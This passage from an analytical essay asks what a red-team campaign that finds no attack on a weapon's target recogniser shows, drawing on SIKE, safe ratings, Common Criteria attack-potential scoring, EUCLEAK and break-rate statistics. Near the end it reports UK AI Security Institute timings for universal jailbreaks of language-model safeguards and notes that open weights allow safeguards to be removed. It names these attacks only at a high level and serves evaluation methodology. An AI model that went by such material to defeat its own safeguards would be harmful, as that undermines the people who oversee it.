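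They add that finding no failures is evidence that none exist only if the evaluator can justify the population of cases, how the testers sampled from it, and a model of how often such cases will arise in use. As with the zero-failure bound, an official can justify these for random images but not for camouflage that an enemy chooses.

The position paper by Palia and colleagues has illustrative examples but no data on how often clean evaluations mislead people. Their view is less strict than the bare-record view. They let an evaluator find that the evidence supports a narrow claim, partly supports it, or leaves it undecided, but the evaluator must not turn an undecided result into a claim of safety. They also want the record to name anyone who accepts the remaining uncertainty. For a weapon, this would separate the red team, which reports what it did, from the official who accepts the risk.

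How much a failed search means also depends on how good the search methods are. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) contrasts image classifiers with language models. With image classifiers, an attacker who may change each pixel only slightly can write his goal as a formula and have a computer optimise it, and these automated attacks beat human attackers. Language models accept almost any text, and people still find attacks that automated methods miss. The paper notes that the original evaluations of some language-model defences overestimated how robust the defences were.

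A target recogniser seems to fall between these cases. It is an image model, so an attacker can measure progress by the confidence score. But paint, netting and angle give the attacker much more freedom than small changes to pixels, and the eight testers could not use the weights to guide their search. Their failure is probably stronger evidence than a similar failure against a language model, but weaker than a failed full computer search over a small, well-defined set of changes.

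### SIKE

The sceptics' strongest example comes from cryptography. SIKE was a method for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line, designed to resist quantum computers. It was built on SIDH, a scheme that dates from 2011 according to Castryck and Decru's (2023) conference slides. On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to choose new encryption standards.

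Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, published a method for recovering the secret keys. Their program took about 62 minutes on a single processor core to break SIKEp434, the version meant for NIST's lowest security level, and 20 hours and 37 minutes to break the version meant for the highest. According to Communications of the ACM, they told SIKE's designers about the attack on 22 July and posted the paper on 30 July. Other researchers soon cut the time to minutes (Quanta Magazine, *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, 2022).

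The attack relied on a new idea and needed very little computing. In SIDH, each person takes a secret route from one elliptic curve (a kind of mathematical curve) to another, then publishes the end point and the positions of a few marked points. In SIKEp434, one person's route (Bob's) is equivalent to a secret number with 137 digits in base 3. The best general attacks needed roughly 10³² steps against this version, a number that grows with the fourth root of the scheme's main parameter.

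Castryck and Decru found a way to check a few digits of the secret at a time. The attacker guesses the first digits, uses the marked points to join two curves into a single two-dimensional object, and puts that object through a chain of transformations. If the guess is right, the object splits back into two curves at the last step, which almost never happens with a wrong guess. The attacker keeps the right guess and goes on to the next digits. In the basic version he tests digits in pairs, with nine possibilities for each pair, so a secret of b digits takes about 9b/4 chains on average, or about 308 for 137 digits.

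The splitting test relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH. The weakness was therefore in SIDH from the beginning, and the mathematics needed to exploit it was already in print. Just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that two other researchers, Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale, were working on related ideas. An enemy with the same idea could have broken SIKE without telling anyone.

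The cryptographer Christopher Peikert, in an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by StatNano (2022), described "essentially no progress for 11 to 12 years" followed by a total break. He called this unusual because serious attacks normally come soon after a system attracts attention or build up through a series of partial results. There had been some related partial results, though. Castryck and Decru's slides list an earlier attack on variants of SIDH with unbalanced parameters, which SIKE did not use. A red team that breaks a related version of a recogniser should report that break, even if it finds no attack on the version under test.

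Eleven years without a successful attack also involved less searching than it sounds. In the same article, the cryptographer Jonathan Katz guessed that fewer than 50 people in the world understood both the mathematics and the cryptography that the attack required. Eight people may spend ten weeks attacking a weapon's recogniser, and the team may lack the mix of skills that a particular attack requires.

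### An hour by a novice and a year by experts

After the SIKE attack, the NIST mathematician Dustin Moody told Communications of the ACM that nobody can guarantee an encryption method will survive a clever new attack. He said the best that cryptographers can do is report that "a lot of smart people have looked at it for many years" and that no line of attack seems viable. This is close to the bare record that the sceptics recommend. But Moody mentions how many people looked, how able they were and how long they spent, and he would have no reason to if these made no difference.

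Suppose an official must choose between two recognisers that differ only in how they were tested. A novice attacked one for an hour, a team of experts attacked the other for a year, and nobody broke either. If finding no attack shows only that one team failed, the official has no reason to prefer the second recogniser, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

NIST treated longer scrutiny as better evidence of security, so it had not made SIKE a standard when the attack appeared. In July 2022 it had chosen four other methods for standardisation and kept SIKE and three others in the competition because it wanted more time to evaluate them. Castryck told Communications of the ACM that the chosen methods rest on older, harder mathematical problems that many people have studied. Those four methods could still be broken, as Castryck acknowledges, but SIKE's defeat is no reason to give every record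 of survival the same weight.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo says a claim has passed a severe test if it survived a test that would probably have exposed a flaw, had there been one. The novice's hour is not a severe test, because nearly every flawed recogniser would survive it, but a year of expert work may be. In other words, the test must have had high detection power for the particular weakness in question.

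Anderson's model gives a similar answer. If the recogniser had 1,000,000 usable weaknesses instead of 10,000, the eight testers would find 3.2 of them on average, and only about 4% of campaigns would find none. Finding none in 3,200 hours is therefore good evidence that the recogniser doesn't have a million such weaknesses, but almost no evidence that it doesn't have 10,000.

### How likely was exposure?

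The sceptics can accept all of this and reply that nobody knows how likely the team was to expose a flaw. A short calculation shows how much depends on that number. Suppose that, before the campaign, the official thinks the recogniser is as likely as not to have a weakness. Let q be the campaign's detection power for that weakness. A recogniser without a weakness always comes out clean, and one with a weakness comes out clean with probability 1 − q. After a clean campaign, the probability of a weakness is

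(1 − q) / (2 − q)

If q is 90%, the probability falls from 50% to 9%, but if q is 5%, it falls only to 49%. This is a Bayesian version of Mayo's point, since she rates tests and does not assign probabilities to claims. An official who can say only that q is between 5% and 90% has learned very little. He also has no agreed standard for rating the test, since Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research.

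SIKE shows how wrong a guess at q can be. Early in July 2022, after eleven years of public scrutiny, a reasonable person might have put q, the chance that someone would have found a fatal flaw, quite high. But few people had been in a position to find the flaw that broke SIKE, and outsiders learned that only after the attack.

The value of q also depends on the kind of weakness. The eight testers might be very likely to find a printed pattern that hides a tank, but have no chance of finding an attack that none of them has thought of. Suppose the official gives a 25% probability to a weakness of the familiar kind, 25% to one of the unfamiliar kind, and 50% to no weakness. If q is 90% for the familiar kind and zero for the other, a campaign that finds no attack lowers the total probability of a weakness from 50% to 35%. More hours of the same work can never bring it below 33%, because that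 work cannot find the unfamiliar kind.

This is a good objection to the claim that the recogniser has no weakness, but a much less convincing one to the claim that it probably has no weakness of the familiar kind, because the probability of such a weakness fell from 25% to about 3%. The sceptic would have to claim that q is low even for familiar weaknesses, and that claim needs its own evidence. Evaluators can test it by giving the same team a recogniser with a known weakness and seeing whether they find it, though only for kinds of weakness that someone already knows about.

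## Third view: finding no attack shows resistance up to a stated effort

Product certifiers describe an attacker and certify that the product resists him, even though they seldom know how likely their testers were to expose a flaw. An official using this method would say that the recogniser resists a team with a given skill, equipment and working time. This claim goes beyond the record of what eight people did, and it avoids the problem with the zero-failure bound because it contains no failure rate.

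### Minutes against named tools

Burglary-resistant safes are the simplest example. The American testing company UL rates them under its standard 687. To earn the rating TL-15, a safe must withstand 15 minutes of attack with hand tools, drills, grinding points and pressure devices. TL-30 doubles the time and adds cutting wheels and power saws, and TRTL-30 adds cutting torches. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe. In the TL tests, the safe fails if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face.

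A safe earns its rating when attackers fail to open it, and an official whose red team finds no attack has the same kind of result. Nobody takes a TL-30 rating to mean that the safe cannot be opened. The rating also doesn't cover a burglar with a torch, who may need much less than 30 minutes.

The method works well for safes because steel gives way at a fairly predictable rate. A tester who knows the tools and the construction can judge where the quickest cut is and roughly how long it will take. The time needed to defeat a recogniser isn't predictable in this way, because one new idea can succeed in an hour after years of failed attempts, as happened with SIKE.

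### Five factors and a total

Governments that buy secure computer products use a more elaborate scale. Common Criteria is an international standard under which licensed laboratories evaluate products such as bank-card chips, and national authorities certify the results. The evaluators follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which measures an attack by its "attack potential", a total of points for five things the attacker needs:

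- Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- Expertise runs from layman to several experts in different fields.
- Knowledge of the product is public, restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement), sensitive (limited to certain teams at the developer) or critical (known to a few individuals).
- Window of opportunity measures access. It is easy if the attacker needs the product for less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and difficult if he needs a month or a hundred samples.
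- Equipment is standard, specialised (obtainable with some effort) or bespoke.

Motivation is not among the five factors. The methodology treats it as a reason an attacker might acquire skill and resources, and counts those instead. This answers Herley's objection to claims about "a sufficiently motivated attacker".

Smartcard evaluators assign points differently. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives an attack one score for finding it and another for repeating it on another card with written instructions, then adds the two. The guidance also adds points for "open samples", which are cards on which the evaluator can run test software or bypass some protections.

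| Factor | General points | Smartcard points (finding + repeating) |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer | Under an hour 0+0; a day 1+3; a week 2+4; a month 3+6; over a month 5+8; over four months 6+10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 | Layman 0+0; proficient 2+2; expert 5+4; multiple experts 7+6 |
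| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | Public 0+0; restricted 2+2; sensitive 4+3; critical 6+5; a higher grade of critical 9, finding only |
| Access | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 | Under 10 samples 0+0; under 30 1+2; under 100 2+4; over 100 3+6 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 | None 0+0; standard 1+2; specialised 3+4; bespoke 5+6; multiple bespoke 7+8 |
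| Open samples | Not scored | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9, finding only |

Vulnerability assessment has five levels, each with a pass mark. A product fails a level if the evaluators find a working attack that scores below that mark.

| Level | The product resists attackers with this potential | General pass mark | Smartcard pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic | 10 | 16 |
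| 3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | 21 |
| 4 | Moderate | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | High | 25 | 31 |

ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) lists a December 2025 final text of the guidance as the applicable version. The industry group GlobalPlatform (2026) still gives the same smartcard marks.

The methodology gives the example of a login code of four to six digits. Its rules leave 5,026 possible four-digit codes, and a lock on repeated errors limits an attacker to about one guess a minute. The attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. In the example, this attack scores 1 point, far below the lowest pass mark. The evaluator can calculate the effort without making any guesses because he knows how many codes there are and how fast anyone can try them. By contrast, nobody knows how many arrangements of paint and netting might hide a tank.

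The points are conventions. Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and lets certifiers adjust them for a type of technology. It also warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may together make a product easier to attack.

### Two scores for one weakness

Suppose that after the invented campaign, two other teams, each with a captured drone, find printed patterns that hide a tank from the recogniser. The first team has only the drone and finds its pattern after 14 weeks of trials on an automated camera rig. The second also has the model's weights and computes its pattern in ten days on an ordinary workstation.

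| Factor | Team with the unit | Points | Team with the unit and the weights | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 14 weeks | 13 | Ten days | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | What the unit reveals | 0 | Weights known to a few individuals | 11 |
| Access | Captured unit, no time limit | 0 | Captured unit, no time limit | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised rig and software | 4 | Standard | 0 |
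| Total | | 23 | | 19 |

The recogniser still passes at level 4 after the first attack, so an official could say that it resists Moderate attackers. The second attack lowers it to level 3, and the lower total determines the result because one attack below the mark is enough to fail a product.

The 11 points for the weights depend on how well the developer guards them, and every drone carries a copy. If an enemy can read the weights from a captured drone's memory, those 11 points no longer apply. The total falls to 8 plus whatever points the extraction adds, and at 8 the recogniser would fail at every level. The invented campaign provides no evidence about extraction, because its rules forbade the testers to tamper with the drone's computers.

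The smartcard guidance lets a laboratory save testing time by borrowing samples that an enemy would struggle to get. The laboratory then scores the attack twice, once as a real attacker would have to carry it out and once as the laboratory did it, with points added for the borrowed samples. The lower total usually counts. A weapons office could likewise lend its red team the model's weights and add points for the effort an enemy would need to obtain them. This would save testing time and still be fair to the developer.

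### When there is no attack to score

Both totals rate an attack that somebody has found. Under the methodology, evaluators list possible attacks, estimate the points for each, and test those that need it. They then compare only the successful attacks with the pass mark. If none succeeded, the product passes. The certificate therefore depends on whether the evaluators thought of the right attacks.

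An official might try to score the campaign itself. Ten weeks is worth 10 points, expert testers 6 and specialised equipment 4, for a total of 20. That total does not justify a claim of resistance to Moderate attackers, because a campaign that scores 20 can miss an attack on the recogniser that scores much less. The Marines who approached the DARPA prototype under a cardboard box were laymen with standard equipment, and their attack would score 0 or 1.

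Common Criteria deals with this partly by prescribing how the evaluators must search. At level 1 they look for known weaknesses in public sources. At level 2 they also draw on their experience of similar products, and at level 3 they examine parts of the design that look risky. At levels 4 and 5 they must plan a structured analysis of all the design evidence. From level 3 up, the public sources include conference papers and university theses.

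Design evidence for a chip consists of documents and code that an expert can read, whereas a methodical reading of a recogniser's weights, the closest equivalent, would reveal much less. The scheme's vulnerability assessment also excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, so it would not have covered the attack on SIKE. This matters for a recogniser because its most serious weaknesses are likely to be in the learned model, which plays a role similar to the algorithm's.

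Testing time is limited too. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at level 5, after the vulnerability analysis is complete. The invented campaign used about 18 person-months, which is long by this standard. Evaluators who run out of time may extrapolate from partial results. For example, they can switch off some of a card's protections, measure how much information leaks, and estimate how many measurements an attacker would need with the protections on. ENISA requires a reasoned basis for such estimates and does not accept intuition or a lucky success. A red team that lowers the recogniser's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 has a partial result, but there is no known rule for converting this into the hours needed for a break, and a team with no partial results cannot extrapolate at all.

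Evaluators must also report residual weaknesses, meaning those that only a stronger attacker could use. FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, which also certifies products, asks only for those that an attacker one category stronger could use because, it says, evaluators typically won't recognise the harder ones "as potential vulnerabilities in the first place". An empty list is therefore little evidence of what a much stronger attacker could do.

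### Eighty evaluations and one flaw

Attackers outside the scheme have later broken chips that passed at the top levels. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, describes a flaw in the cryptographic library of Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. Such a chip uses a secret one-time number to sign each message, and the time the library took to process this number varied slightly with its value. Roche held a probe near the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions during a few signatures, and worked out the private key. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites, and could then have made a working copy of it.

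According to Roche, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 evaluations. In a passage that a reader posted on Schneier on Security (2024), he says the evaluations ran from 2010 to 2024 and were at level 4 for chips that protect computers at start-up and level 5 for the others. Roche began disclosing the flaw on 19 April 2024, and Infineon confirmed on 26 July that it had tested a patch, as SC Media reported. He published his findings in September.

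The attack takes a few minutes with the device and about a day of computing, which Roche thinks more engineering could cut to under an hour. His equipment cost €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. The hard part was understanding the library, so Roche bought a card with a similar chip that could run his own programs. According to his slides, that card had itself been certified since 2018.

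ENISA's smartcard points give a rough score for the attack. For finding it, more than a month of work scores 5, an expert 5, specialised equipment 3, and the substitute card 2, because the card was on sale but its usefulness was not public knowledge. For repeating it, less than a day scores 3, a proficient attacker 2, and the equipment 4. The total is 24, which corresponds to resistance against Enhanced-Basic attackers, two steps below High. More generous ratings for time and expertise raise the total to 30, one short of the 31 needed for High. A certifier could reach 31 only by arguing that even repeating the attack takes experts in several fields.

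If that score is about right, the claim "resists attackers with High attack potential" was always false for these chips, even though the evaluators had found no such attack. The scheme's mistake was to infer resistance from the failure to find an attack.

If the 80 evaluations had been independent, the zero-failure formula would put each one's chance of finding this flaw at no more than 3.7%. They were probably far from independent, because evaluators who test a smartcard product built on a certified chip are not supposed to repeat the chip's own evaluation. Many of the 80 may never have looked at the library afresh. This flaw is famous because everyone missed it, so it doesn't show that evaluations miss most flaws. Roche names two earlier attacks on secure chips, ROCA and TPM-Fail, but we can't calculate from three cases how often certificates are wrong.

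The certificates were still of some use. Most thieves don't have Roche's skill or a probe, and he advises people to keep using their YubiKeys because a login without one is easier to attack. A buyer of login keys can accept the remaining risk, since few attackers will both steal the key and understand the chip, but a weapon's enemies include states, which can do both.

### What a weapons scale would need

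Certifiers have adapted the method before. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to hardware devices* adapts it for "security boxes" and keeps access to units and window of opportunity as factors. EN 17640, a European standard for fixed-length evaluations, includes a way to calculate attack potential in an annex, according to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022). The fixed-length format would suit a campaign with a ten-week budget.

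A weapons version would have to assume that attackers routinely have captured hardware. Smartcard evaluators already assume that an attacker can buy cards and study them without a time limit. Drones crash on enemy territory, so access should probably score 0 once a type has been in combat for some time. Scoring access as difficult would add 10 points, which would move our 23-point attack from High to Beyond High. The recogniser would then pass at level 5 instead of level 4 without having changed.

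The scale also handles large teams badly, because it counts elapsed time and ignores the number of people. If a state put ten times as many experts on the 14-week attack and the work divided evenly, they would finish in ten days. The attack would then score 12 instead of 23, and the recogniser would pass only at levels 1 and 2. Work rarely divides that well, but a claim about state attackers should give the size of the team and the labour in hours. The scale also distinguishes poorly between the hardest attacks. The highest points for every factor add up to 57, but every score from 25 upwards falls into one category, "Beyond High". An attack that takes seven months and one that takes a state laboratory five years both get 19 points for time.

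Adding the score for finding an attack to the score for repeating it is also a problem, because an army has to find a pattern only once, however many tanks it paints. Under an ENISA rule for a similar case, repeating an attack earns no points if breaking one card reveals a master key common to all of them. A pattern that fools every drone of a type is much like a master key. A weapons scale should report the two scores separately and count a pattern as a break only if it works at realistic ranges, angles and light levels.

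Developers also often start from a published model and train it further on their own images. Common Criteria treats a design based heavily on public sources as public or at most restricted knowledge. An enemy could practise on the published model, as Roche practised on the card he bought, so adding points for secret weights would overstate how hard the attack is.

### The words the scheme allows

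The holder of a level 4 certificate can claim roughly that this version of the product, in its intended environment, resists attackers with Moderate attack potential. This implies that only an attacker with High potential or more can exploit any remaining weakness. The holder can't claim that the product has no weaknesses, since even a level 5 product may have known ones that only a "beyond High" attacker can exploit. The certificate also doesn't cover other versions or environments, and it doesn't support a percentage chance of a break, which would need a different kind of argument. It is valid only for a limited period.

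The eight testers' work does not support that sentence as things stand, because they lacked the design evidence that level 4 requires and their rules excluded attacks through the drone's computers and training data. An official could make a narrower claim in the same form: "In the evaluator's judgement, this build resists attacks with paint, netting and printed patterns by an expert team that has the drone but not its weights and works for up to ten weeks." The words "in the evaluator's judgement" are important because the campaign log shows only that one such team failed. An evaluator has to sign for the further claim that a comparable team would also fail, and give reasons. If no evaluator is willing to sign, the official can report only what the log records.

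## Fourth view: the time taken to find an attack supports a probability

A rating such as "resists Moderate attackers" doesn't give an official a percentage. Supporters of the fourth view think the official can calculate one from the hours that a red team spent. If eight testers found nothing in 3,200 hours, a similar enemy team is unlikely to succeed in its first few hours, and a statistician can estimate how quickly its chances of success grow after that. This would also give a team that finds no attack something to report. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, found that research on red teaming and penetration testing yields lists of specific weaknesses but no measure of security.

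The idea comes from reliability engineering, where engineers state the probability that a machine will run for a given time without failing. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, looked for an equivalent in security. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort rather than clock time, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort covers the attacker's hours, money and experience, including any practice on a different system. They write R(e) for the probability that the next breach takes more than an amount e of effort.

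R(e) describes the system under a given amount of attack effort. It doesn't give the probability that an enemy will fool the drone during its ten years in service, which also depends on how much effort enemies spend in that time. Littlewood and colleagues treat the two questions separately, partly because data on attackers' effort are hard to get. To estimate the probability over the drone's service life, an official would also need an estimate of enemy effort from intelligence staff.

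### A clean campaign as an unfinished observation

Doctors have a similar problem at the end of a drug trial. If a patient is still alive after five years, the doctors know only that the patient survived for more than five years. Leaving out the survivors would make the drug look worse than it is, because the average survival time would cover only the patients who died. Statisticians therefore count the time every patient spent in the trial. They call the survivors' records censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened.

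A campaign that finds no attack gives a censored record of the time to first break, because it shows only that the time is longer than the hours spent. Suppose that red teams attacked four earlier builds of the recogniser, broke three of them after 150, 400 and 900 hours, and stopped work on the fourth after 2,000 hours without a break. Averaging only the three successes gives one break every 483 hours. Including the hours on the fourth build gives three breaks in 3,450 hours, or one every 1,150. Adding the 3,200 hours spent on the current build without a break gives one every 2,217.

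This calculation assumes that all five builds are equally hard to break, which is probably false because the developer will have repaired each weakness that a red team found and may have introduced others. But averaging only the past successes would underestimate the time to first break, and the current campaign alone has no breaks to average.

### The chance of a break in the next A hours

The simplest model assumes a constant break rate. In every hour the team has the same small chance of a first break, however long it has already worked. If the rate is λ per hour, the probability of getting through H hours without a break is e^(−λH). The official can then ask, as he did with the 2,000 attempts, how high λ could be before a clean campaign became a one-in-twenty event:

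e^(−λH) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/H ≈ 3/H

For 3,200 hours, the highest plausible rate is one break every 1,068 hours. An enemy who works for A hours at that rate succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−λA). Putting in the value of λ gives a 95% upper bound on his chances:

1 − 0.05^(A/H)

For an enemy who spends 3,200 hours, as the red team did, the bound is 95%, the same as counting the whole campaign as one trial gives. The constant rate also gives bounds for shorter attacks: 26% for an enemy who spends 320 hours, and below 5% only up to about 55 hours, less than a day's work for eight people.

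A Bayesian statistician would start by treating the break rate as unknown and giving every possible value the same weight, which is known as a flat prior. After H clean hours, the weight on each rate λ is proportional to e^(−λH), so high rates lose most of theirs. Averaging the enemy's chance of failure, e^(−λA), over these weights gives H/(H + A), and his chance of a break is therefore

A/(H + A)

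This gives a 9% chance that the red team will find an attack in the next 320 hours and a 50% chance in the next 3,200, which is as long as the recogniser has already survived.

| Enemy's hours | 95% upper bound | Bayesian estimate, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 168 | 15% | 5% |
| 320 | 26% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 24% |
| 3,200 | 95% | 50% |

Both columns assume that an hour of the enemy's work is as productive as an hour of the red team's. Even so, to keep the bound at 5%, a red team must work about 58 times as long as the enemy without finding an attack. Against an enemy who spends 400 hours, that is about 23,400 hours, or 73 weeks for the eight testers. Keeping the Bayesian estimate at 5% takes 19 times the enemy's hours, which is 7,600 hours or 24 weeks.

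### Why the two figures differ

The two methods agree about the break rate. Under the flat prior, after 3,200 clean hours, the probability that the rate is below one break per 1,068 hours is exactly 95%. The upper bound is the enemy's chance of success at that pessimistic rate, while the Bayesian estimate averages the chance over all rates and gives most of the weight to much lower ones. The 26% is therefore the highest chance of success that the campaign leaves plausible, and an official who reads it as the estimated chance has misunderstood it. Given the prior, the estimate is 9%.

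The prior is the weak point of the Bayesian figure. A flat prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it gives a rate between one and two breaks an hour as much weight as a rate between zero and one. With H = 0, the formula gives a 100% chance of a break in any amount of time, so the official starts out certain that the recogniser will be broken at once. Another conventional prior weights each rate by one over its square root, which favours low rates and reduces the estimates to about 5% for 320 hours and 29% for 3,200.

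An official with a record of earlier builds can use that record in place of either convention. If his starting opinion is equivalent to three breaks in 3,450 hours, as with the invented builds, the chance of a break in 320 hours is 13% after the clean campaign. The flat prior gives a lower figure, 9%, because it doesn't include the breaks in the record. If the repairs since then were good, 13% is too pessimistic, but the official can't tell from the calculation whether they were.

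Littlewood and colleagues accept that such probabilities are personal but argue that they are no less scientific for it. They also argue that a system's owner and its attacker should be expected to reach different probabilities, since the owner doesn't know which attacks are coming and the attacker doesn't know which will work. A percentage in an acceptance file is therefore incomplete without its prior. I would put the upper bound beside it, since the bound needs no prior and is harder to adjust.

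### When the break rate changes

The constant rate is well justified for ordinary software, because a program receives a long stream of inputs, each with a small chance of triggering a fault, and earlier inputs have little effect on later ones. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this justification carries over to attackers, who choose what to try next.

Attackers try their best ideas first. If the eight testers spent their first fortnight on the patterns most likely to work, the break rate fell in later weeks as they moved on to less promising ones. Attackers also learn from failure, which raises the rate. A thief trying passwords at random, without repeating any, has a better chance with each guess because fewer remain. Littlewood and colleagues point out that he could sell his list of failed guesses to another thief. The log of 2,000 failed attempts on the recogniser would likewise be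 useful to an enemy, because it would show which attempts not to repeat.

They suggest that the two tendencies might cancel out, which would make a constant rate a fair approximation, but they leave the question to experiments. A small extension of the model shows that the answer matters a great deal. Suppose that the probability of staying clean for e hours is 0.05^((e/H)^k). With k = 1 the rate is constant, with k = ½ it halves whenever the effort quadruples, and with k = 2 it doubles whenever the effort doubles. In all three cases a campaign of H = 3,200 hours has a one-in-twenty chance of staying clean, so we can't tell from a clean result which one holds.

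| Break rate | Same team works another 320 hours | New team works its first 320 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with effort (k = ½) | 14% | 61% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 26% | 26% |
| Rises with effort (k = 2) | 47% | 3% |

If the rate is constant, it makes no difference whether the enemy starts afresh or takes over where the red team stopped. Otherwise it makes a large difference. An enemy who has stolen the log is close to being the same team carrying on, while one who has never seen a drone of this type is a new team. The 61% figure also depends on the new team's best ideas being different from those that have already failed. A team with the same training would probably begin by repeating the red team's early failures, and its chances would be nearer 14%.

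When teams differ in skill, the rate of finding attacks appears to fall even if no team's rate changes. Suppose that half of all qualified teams can break the recogniser, at a rate of one break per 1,000 hours, and the other half never will because they lack a necessary skill. A capable team has only a 4% chance of finding no break in 3,200 hours, so a team that has found none almost certainly lacks the skill. Its chance of succeeding in another 320 hours is about 1%. But a new team drawn from the same pool still has a 14% chance in 320 hours and a 48% chance in 3,200. The official has therefore learned only about the first team's skill and nothing about the recogniser.

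The models also differ in what they assume about very long attacks. *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks*, by Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues, starts from the premise that any system can be compromised "when given enough time". Both formulas imply the same, since they approach 100% as A grows. Littlewood and colleagues leave open the possibility that some systems would survive unlimited effort. If the recogniser is one of them, the figures for long attacks are too high. The experience with Go programs suggests that it is not safe to assume a learned model would survive.

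### Timing student intruders

Littlewood and colleagues proposed settling such questions by having "tame" attackers attack a real system and recording what they did, and some of them then tried it. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which 10 to 15 final-year computer engineering students were to attack a network of 22 workstations that other people were using at the time. The students had ordinary user accounts and could touch the workstations but not the file server. The researchers planted no weaknesses, and thought there was a substantial risk that nobody would break in.

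The researchers' first difficulty was measuring effort, which was supposed to combine the attacker's education, skill and experience with his time and money. They had no formula for this, so they reduced the problem by picking students of similar ability who all used computers in their spare time. This is sensible for an experiment, but an enemy's team will not be matched to the red team in this way. Two years later, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, were still investigating how to measure effort and reward.

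*Security intrusion process* (1997) uses undergraduates' attacks on a distributed computer system to hypothesize that intruders go through a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. Few breaches should occur during the learning phase. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) also proposes three phases, and notes that very little work had been done to model the process quantitatively.

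If this is right, clean hours from the learning phase are weak evidence. Suppose the eight testers spent their first 800 combined hours getting to know the drone. Only the other 2,400 hours are then good evidence about an enemy who already knows it, and the bound on his chance of finding an attack in 320 hours rises from 26% to 33%. An enemy who doesn't yet know the drone would also have to spend some of his hours learning it. An official could make this correction if the campaign log recorded when the team moved from familiarisation to serious attacks.

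Studies of students breaking into workstations in the 1990s are a poor guide to the rates for a modern recogniser, and so is later work on industrial control systems. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, estimate the expected time to compromise part of a system from the attacker's skill level and the known vulnerabilities. An official whose red team found nothing has no known vulnerabilities to enter into the model, so he would be relying on a guess about the attacker's skill.

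### Ten minutes and seven hours

More recent timings come from language models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and measures how long its experts take to defeat the safeguards that stop a model from answering harmful requests. The experts must find a universal attack, which works across many such requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In one test, on requests related to biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes. In a second test, six months later on a different model, it took more than 7 hours.

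The ratio is about 42 to 1, but each figure comes from a single break. If breaks occur at a constant rate, one break after 10 minutes is compatible with an average time to first break of 3 minutes to 6.6 hours, and one break after 7 hours with an average of 1.9 to 277 hours. These ranges overlap, but if the two models had been equally hard to break, a gap at least this large in the second model's favour would have occurred only about 2% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The institute also chose this pair as an example of progress, and two tests picked at random might have shown less improvement.

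The experts got through the first model's safeguards quickly because a publicly known weakness still worked on it, but they had to develop a new attack against the second. The 10 minutes is therefore mostly the time needed to look up an attack, while the 7 hours is the time needed to invent one, and a single break rate can't describe both. A team that had stopped after six hours on the second model would have reported finding no attack. The formula would have given a bound of 39% on the chance that an attacker would succeed with one more hour, and the actual team succeeded in a little over an hour more.

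The institute found that the time needed to find an attack varied widely. Some recent models were broken by basic, widely available attacks, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could take much longer to break for biological requests than for other harmful requests. Models with public weights were broken very quickly, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences.

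The recogniser, too, can be attacked by different routes and with different levels of access to its weights, so the official would need a separate break rate for each combination, and each rate would need its own clean hours.

The UK AI Security Institute has also found a universal attack on every system it tested, so its data include no campaign that ended without one. Timing data often have this problem. Littlewood and colleagues advised researchers to begin with systems of modest security, because only those would be broken often enough to study. They noted that attempts to demonstrate very high reliability in software had been unsuccessful. An official accepting a weapon wants a low probability for a system that nobody has broken, but such systems provide the fewest observations for checking the model.

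### From effort curves to a risk estimate

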